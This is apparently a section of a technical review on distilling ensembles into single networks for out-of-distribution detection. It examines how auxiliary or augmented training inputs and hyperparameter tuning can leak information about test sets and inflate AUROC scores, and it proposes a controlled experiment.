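### Softer targets for customer requests

*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the student's targets without changing its output. The teacher is a single BERT model, rather than an ensemble, that sorts bank customers' requests into 77 categories. Additional terms in the teacher's training loss reward higher entropy on requests that it misclassifies or that are difficult for it to classify.

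A second step corrects the teacher's mistakes. When the most probable class $k^*$ is wrong, the method moves some of its probability to the true class *y*:

$$\delta=\min\big\{0.5\,p_T(k^*),\;0.7\,\big(p_T(k^*)-p_T(y)\big)\big\}$$

If the teacher gives 0.6 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the right one, δ is 0.21 and the new target gives them 0.39 and 0.51. The probabilities of all other classes stay the same.

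Kim and colleagues trained both the teacher and the student on the bank requests alone, and switched off the data augmentation that one competing method normally uses. They tested whether the student's confidence could separate bank requests from other texts. On CLINC150, a broad collection of requests to assistants, the student's AUROC was 94.5%, against 93.9% for the best competing student. On MASSIVE, a similar collection, it was 96.8% against 95.8%. CLINC150 includes some banking requests, so not all of its texts are unfamiliar. The results don't include the teacher or a student trained with plain distillation, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the new targets.

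This caution left the student poorly calibrated. Its calibration error on bank requests was 0.359, against 0.039 for the best competitor, because it was far less confident than its accuracy warranted. Kim and colleagues emphasise calibration error on wrong predictions only, where their student scored 0.277 and the others at least 0.747. But accuracy on wrong predictions is zero, so this number is the average confidence in mistakes, and any student that is less confident about everything will lower it. The AUROC for separating the student's correct answers from its mistakes is better evidence. It was 92%, against 83% with plain distillation, and a uniform loss of confidence would not have produced that gain.

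### Why scores from different papers can't be subtracted

The difference in AUROC alone is not enough to compare these students with those trained on added inputs. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Park and colleagues both use CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the OOD set, but the AUROC of their ensembles' knowledge uncertainty ranged from 87.6% to 94.0%, depending on the networks and how they were trained. That range is wider than most of the gains in question. The choice of uncertainty score matters nearly as much, since switching from knowledge to total uncertainty raised the ResNet-50 ensemble's AUROC from 89.5% to 94.9%.

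Subtracting each teacher's score from its student's can reverse a ranking. The latent factor student scores 93.6%, almost five points above the ResNet-18 credal student's 88.7%, but the credal student is one point ahead of its own ensemble when measured by knowledge uncertainty, while the latent factor student is slightly behind its own. Comparing each student with its own teacher is fairer but still imperfect, because a weak teacher is easier to beat.

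A fair test would train each type of student with and without the added inputs, keeping the networks, test images and scoring the same. If a study introduces a new output and new inputs together, an improvement that the output would have brought alone may be mistaken for an effect of the inputs. Malinin and colleagues separated the two in their experiment with auxiliary images, and on CIFAR-10 the Dirichlet output and the added images each raised the scores.

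## When the added inputs resemble the test inputs

Even a study that trains the same student with and without added inputs can give misleading results if those inputs are too similar to other data in the experiment. Added inputs that are close to the familiar data may teach the student little about unfamiliar inputs, or may make it less confident on images it should recognise. If the added inputs resemble the OOD test images, the student can score well by recognising a kind of image it has already trained on, and its score will overstate how well it would detect kinds it has not trained on.

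### Crops and street numbers

Englesson and Azizpour's transfer set contains cropped and mirrored CIFAR photographs, and their OOD test set, SVHN, contains street-number digits. The photographs don't resemble the digits, so if the new targets made the student more cautious on SVHN, it wasn't because the student had learned to recognise digits. Englesson and Azizpour also chose their settings by negative log-likelihood on held-out familiar images, so SVHN should not have influenced those choices.

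The more serious risk for this procedure is that the crops are too close to the training data. One can check this before training any student, by comparing the ensemble's prediction for each crop with its prediction for the original:

$$I=\mathbb{E}_{x,a}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid a(x))\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

If *I* is close to zero, the stored and fresh labels are nearly identical, so the two procedures train nearly the same student and any difference on SVHN is probably due to chance. The two predictions for the badly cropped airplane earlier differ by 1.28 nats. If one crop in a hundred were like that and the rest changed nothing, the average would be only 0.013 nats. A large *I* would show that the crops change the targets, but not that the change helps on unfamiliar images.

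The crops may also make the student less sure of whole airplanes, which only the missing results on familiar test images could reveal.

Harsher alterations or images from another dataset would move the added inputs away from the training data, but would also make it more likely that some of those inputs resemble a test set.

### The Prior Network's perfect score

The Prior Network, a comparison model in the experiments of Malinin and colleagues, seems to have benefited from auxiliary training images that resembled the test inputs. It has the same Dirichlet output as their distribution-distilled student and trained on the same images, but without a teacher. Its targets for familiar images came from the true labels, while its target for auxiliary images was a flat Dirichlet, which makes every possible set of class probabilities equally likely. As in outlier exposure, someone had to mark the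 auxiliary images as outliers beforehand.

The table gives AUROC in percent, computed from total uncertainty. The student in the fourth column trained on the same auxiliary images, but with the ensemble's labels.

| Familiar / auxiliary images | OOD test images | Single network | Distribution-distilled student | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.3 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
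| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 70.5 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 67.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 100.0 |

The Prior Network, trained with Tiny ImageNet as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, separated CIFAR-100 from the familiar images perfectly. On LSUN scenes, it did worse than a single network trained without outliers. Malinin and colleagues attribute the weak scores to an unsuitable choice of outlier images and mention the perfect score only as an exception.

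Differences in content are unlikely to explain a score of 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that some Tiny ImageNet images overlap with CIFAR, so a detector that relied only on content should rank some pairs wrongly.

The origin of the images is a more likely cause. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, and their images are 32 by 32 pixels, while Tiny ImageNet's are 64 by 64. A network usually takes inputs of one size, so either the CIFAR images or the Tiny ImageNet images need resizing, which changes their sharpness. The Prior Network could have learned to be uncertain about any image with the texture of a CIFAR image, regardless of what it showed. It would then be uncertain about every CIFAR-100 image, but this would not help with LSUN. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and Malinin and colleagues did not test it.

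The other two tasks, neither of which produced a perfect score, fit the explanation. In both, the familiar and auxiliary images came from Tiny Images, so the network could not separate them by source or resolution and had to use their content. It did well when the auxiliary images showed a hundred kinds of object, but when they showed only ten, it scored 73.4% on Tiny ImageNet, below the ensemble's 76.6%.

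Reporting only the average over the two test sets for the Tiny ImageNet task would have hidden the problem and ranked the Prior Network first, with about 82% against the ensemble's 72% or so.

The Prior Network was also much less well calibrated on familiar images than a single network, with a calibration error of 0.379 versus 0.093 on CIFAR-100 and 0.391 versus 0.183 on Tiny ImageNet. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the flat targets made it underconfident. This is plausible for CIFAR-100, where the outliers look much like the familiar images. It is a less complete explanation for Tiny ImageNet, because a network that can separate the two sets perfectly could be unsure about the outliers and stay confident about the familiar images.

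### Whether teacher labels leak less

The distribution-distilled student trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the Prior Network, but neither it nor the ordinary student gained anything from them on CIFAR-100.

The distillation loss gives one reason to expect this. Suppose a student notices only that an image comes from CIFAR, and makes the same prediction for all such images. With uniform labels this shortcut is perfect, because every CIFAR image has the same target. With teacher labels, the targets vary from image to image. The best single prediction is then the average of the teacher's predictions, $\bar p_T$, and the shortcut leaves a loss of

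$$H\big(\bar p_T\big)-\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The shortcut student's loss has the same form as knowledge uncertainty, with images in place of ensemble members. If the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.1) for half of the added images and (0.1, 0.9) for the rest, the shortcut student predicts (0.5, 0.5) for all of them and has a loss of 0.368 nats per image. Training can reduce that loss only if the student's predictions depend on what each image shows.

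Teacher labels also limit how much this resemblance can inflate the student's score. A student that copies its ensemble closely on images like those in the test set, but poorly on others, would approach the ensemble's AUROC on that test but would not reach 100% unless the ensemble did. The score would still be misleading because it would overstate how well the student copies the ensemble on other images.

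The evidence from Malinin and colleagues can't settle the question, because both students were already so close to the ensemble without any added images that even a large leak would have been hard to detect.

The positive results are easier to defend. The ordinary CIFAR-100 student, trained with added CIFAR-10 images, gained 6.8 points on LSUN, which shows scenes, and 5.7 on Tiny ImageNet. If the student had only learned to recognise images like the added ones, it should have gained more on Tiny ImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, shows individual objects. A shared source can't explain these gains either.

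### Two pools of outliers

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, varied the outliers and kept the training method the same. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using as outliers either 300,000 random images or YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million photographs from Flickr. They also tested open-set recognition, in which a network trains on some classes and must detect others, usually from the same or a closely related dataset. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, with the largest logit as the score.

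| Test images | No outliers | 300,000 random images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| iSUN | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Places365 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| **Average of the six OOD sets** | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| **Average of four open-set tests** | 90.3 | 93.6 | 88.6 |

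The random images did better than YFCC-15M on both averages. On the open-set tests, YFCC-15M did worse than using no outliers. Wang and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure may work because the outlier pool resembles the test images. When they projected the networks' internal features onto a plane, the features of the random images generally overlapped more with those of the test sets than the features of YFCC-15M did.

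They also measured the similarity directly. For each of the *N* images in an OOD test set, they found the *K* closest images in the outlier pool and averaged the distances:

$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\big(z_i,\,a_{ik}\big)$$

The vector $z_i$ is the feature vector of a test image, and $a_{ik}$ is the feature vector of its *k*-th nearest outlier. Detection got worse as the distance between test images and their nearest outliers grew, and a second measure of distance gave the same result. This agrees with the distance term in the theoretical bound for outlier exposure.

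YFCC-15M did better than the random images on Textures and Places365, the two sets Wang and colleagues name as examples of overlap with the random images. Its lower OOD average comes from iSUN and the resized LSUN images. Without those two sets, YFCC-15M averages 99.1% and the random images 98.6%. The resized LSUN images have visible artefacts, so the advantage of the random images on the OOD sets may have little to do with content. The five-point difference on the open-set tests is better evidence that the choice of pool matters.

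The random images also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 95.5% without outliers to 94.2%, while YFCC-15M left it at 95.5%. This loss would be expected if the random images are closer than YFCC-15M to the CIFAR photographs as well as to the test sets, but the two pools differ in too many ways to be sure.

On larger datasets, Wang and colleagues found no pool that helped overall. They trained ResNet-50 networks with outliers from either Places or YFCC-15M and tested them on new ImageNet classes and on unseen types of bird, car and aircraft. The eight scores average 84.1% without outliers, 81.0% with Places and 74.2% with YFCC-15M. (The paper prints a lower average for YFCC-15M, 71.1%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) Still, Places slightly raised the scores on new ImageNet classes, from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier half. In the small experiments, the images most similar to an OOD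 test image were usually in the outlier pool, but in the large ones they were often familiar images.

### Tuning on novel images

Information about the test inputs can also enter through the choice of settings, without any change to the training images. Li and Hoiem demonstrated this with a method called novelty-weighted scaling. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it uses a higher temperature for images that a separate detector considers novel:

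$$T(x)=T_0+T_1\cdot\text{novelty}(x)$$

The novelty score runs from 0 to 1. With $T_0=1$ and $T_1=2$, a two-class network with logits of 4 and 0 would be 98% confident about an image with a novelty of 0 and 79% confident about one with a novelty of 1.

When Li and Hoiem chose the two constants on familiar validation images, the best value of $T_1$ was usually zero, which reduces the method to ordinary temperature scaling. They then tuned on a mixture of familiar and novel faces, which they describe as cheating. With this tuning, novelty-weighted scaling of a single network had the lowest negative log-likelihood on the gender task, at 0.297. Ordinary temperature scaling reached 0.328 and a calibrated ensemble of ten networks reached 0.313, both tuned on the same mixture.

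Distillation has many more settings to choose, including the temperature, the weight on the true labels, the length of training and the strength of the alterations. A researcher who tries ten kinds of alteration and keeps the one that gives the highest entropy on SVHN has tuned on SVHN, even if the transfer set contains no digits. The choice of auxiliary dataset can leak information in the same way.

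### Rules that keep outliers apart

Researchers can separate training outliers from test outliers by image, by category or by source. Li and Hoiem separated them by image, which is the weakest of the three. Their auxiliary images for the cat-dog task came from ImageNet, which contains over a hundred dog breeds, so the student may well have trained on some of the "novel" breeds.

Zhang and colleagues admit that in the first version of their benchmark, some training outliers shared categories with test outliers, which reduced OOD detection to trivial supervised classification. The current version has three sets of outliers with no categories in common. For the CIFAR tasks, it uses TIN-597 for training, 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for choosing settings, and the remaining OOD images for the final test. The second set matters because, as they point out, several earlier methods had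 used test images to choose their settings.

TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet contain different categories, but both take their images from ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is half of the near-OOD test on which outlier exposure gained eight points for a CIFAR-100 network. If the score on the other half, CIFAR-10, had stayed at about 80%, a Tiny ImageNet score of 97% would account for the whole gain. The average alone doesn't show whether the network learned to detect new objects in general or mainly photographs from ImageNet. The validation images also come from Tiny ImageNet, so settings chosen on them may favour ImageNet photographs too.

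*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a stricter rule for which outliers a network can train on. It tests networks on 158 time-series datasets from two public archives, including heart recordings and motion-sensor readings. Each dataset in turn served as the familiar one. The others counted as near-OOD if they held the same type of data, such as another set of heart recordings, and as far-OOD if not. A network tested on near-OOD series could train only on far-OOD outliers, and vice versa. Lunardi and colleagues argue that a network could otherwise memorise the signature of a particular dataset, which would inflate its score.

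Under this rule, auxiliary outliers helped only a little. The table gives the percentage of OOD series that the detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The UCR archive contains single-channel series, and the UEA archive contains multichannel ones.

| Archive and test | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| UCR, near-OOD | 12.91 | 12.56 |
| UCR, far-OOD | 2.12 | 1.90 |
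| UEA, near-OOD | 6.05 | 4.94 |
| UEA, far-OOD | 3.30 | 4.21 |

The only clear setback was on far-OOD tests in the UEA archive, where the network had trained on near-OOD outliers. These outliers resemble the familiar data most and the test data least, but their smaller pool may also have contributed. Blending outliers with familiar series reduced the error to 3.03%. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, for classifying familiar series fell from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

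Ordinary outlier exposure did much worse. On near-OOD series, its error was 72.6% on UCR and 76.1% on UEA, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for an ordinary network's confidence score. It had made large gains on the CIFAR benchmarks, where the training and test outliers had a common source. That common source may partly explain the difference, but time series also differ from photographs in many ways. Lunardi and colleagues didn't train a network with overlapping outliers for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much overlap would have inflated the scores.

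Even under Lunardi and colleagues' rule, the near and far groups may share a cue. All series must have the same shape as the familiar ones, so they stretch or compress each OOD series to the right length and copy some of its channels if it has too few. Series with duplicated channels can occur in both groups, and a network could learn from one group to reject them in the other. Their training also stretches cropped familiar series, which should make the change of length less useful as a cue, but it doesn't duplicate channels. Relying on duplicated channels would be the time-series counterpart of the Prior Network's apparent reliance on image resolution.

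### When the unfamiliar inputs are known in advance

Resemblance is arguably the purpose of added inputs. If a hospital knows that its skin-lesion classifier will sometimes receive photographs of tattoos, it would be foolish to leave tattoos out of the transfer set just to keep an experiment pure. Li and Hoiem found that settings chosen on familiar images leave a network overconfident on novel ones, and they suggest collecting a small validation set differently from the training set. Tuning on such a set is fair if its images come from the place where the system will be used and the final test uses other images.

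This reply is right about the system, but the benchmark score still doesn't show how well the system detects unfamiliar kinds of input. The hospital can fairly report how well its classifier detects tattoos, provided that the test photographs are new, but it can't use that number to predict whether the classifier will detect a photograph of a carpet. AUROC is an average over OOD inputs, so the overall score depends on the mix of kinds in the test set. A detector might score 99% on the kinds it trained on and 65% on all others. Its overall AUROC would be 92% if four in five OOD inputs were of known kinds, but 72% if only one in five were.

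A resemblance between the added inputs and the test inputs is useful in practice only if future inputs will share it. Adding an image of a tattoo helps because future tattoos will look like it. Blur from enlarging a small image helps only if future out-of-distribution images have the same blur and in-distribution images do not. Both kinds of resemblance can raise a benchmark score by the same amount.

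### A test for the 2019 procedure

A fair test of Englesson and Azizpour's idea could use one ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks to train the following students, which would all have the same architecture and number of training steps. The teacher's labels would not be mixed with the true labels, to rule out sharpening as an explanation.

| Inputs | Targets | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crops and flips | Stored prediction for the original | Usual practice |
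| Mild crops and flips | Fresh prediction for each crop | The 2019 procedure |
| Severe crops and colour changes | Stored prediction for the original | Effect of the alterations alone |
| Severe crops and colour changes | Fresh prediction for each version | The untested claim about aggressive transformations |
| Mild crops plus auxiliary images | Fresh predictions for all | Effect of other kinds of content |
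| Mild crops plus the same auxiliary images | Fresh predictions for crops, uniform for auxiliary images | Effect of the label |

The auxiliary images would follow the rule of Lunardi and colleagues. Students trained with CIFAR-100 images would be tested on SVHN, Textures and Places365, and students trained with Places365 images would be tested on CIFAR-100. The researchers would use Tiny ImageNet, minus the images that overlap with CIFAR, only to choose settings, and would fix every setting before the final tests.

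Two further checks would measure leakage directly. In the first, the researchers would train extra students with SVHN training images, some students using teacher labels and others using uniform labels, and test them on SVHN test images. Comparing their scores with those of students trained with CIFAR-100 images would show how much resemblance raises the score under each kind of label. In the second, the researchers would enlarge familiar test images and shrink them back, similar to how images from other datasets are resized. If a detector flags many more of these images afterwards, it is reacting to the processing.

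The report on each student should include:

- AUROC for each OOD set separately, using total uncertainty, alongside the scores of the ensemble and a single network
- accuracy, negative log-likelihood, calibration error and the entropy histogram on familiar test images
- the KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged image by image, on familiar images and on each OOD set
- the value of *I* for each kind of alteration.

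The number of runs matters because the effect may be small. Among the ordinary CIFAR-10 students of Malinin and colleagues, the standard deviation of AUROC on LSUN was about 0.65 points. With three students per condition, a difference would have to be about 1.1 points to be twice its standard error. With ten, 0.6 points would be enough. The ensemble scored about five points higher than those students, so ten runs per condition could be enough to detect an improvement that closed an eighth of the gap.

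The most informative comparison is between fresh and stored labels for the same crops. If fresh labels raise AUROC on SVHN and bring the student closer to the ensemble there, without making the student worse on familiar images, the procedure works as Englesson and Azizpour proposed. If entropy rises on both SVHN and familiar images and AUROC doesn't change, the crops have only made the student less confident. If nothing changes and *I* is close to zero for mild crops, the idea has to be tested with the severe alterations instead.
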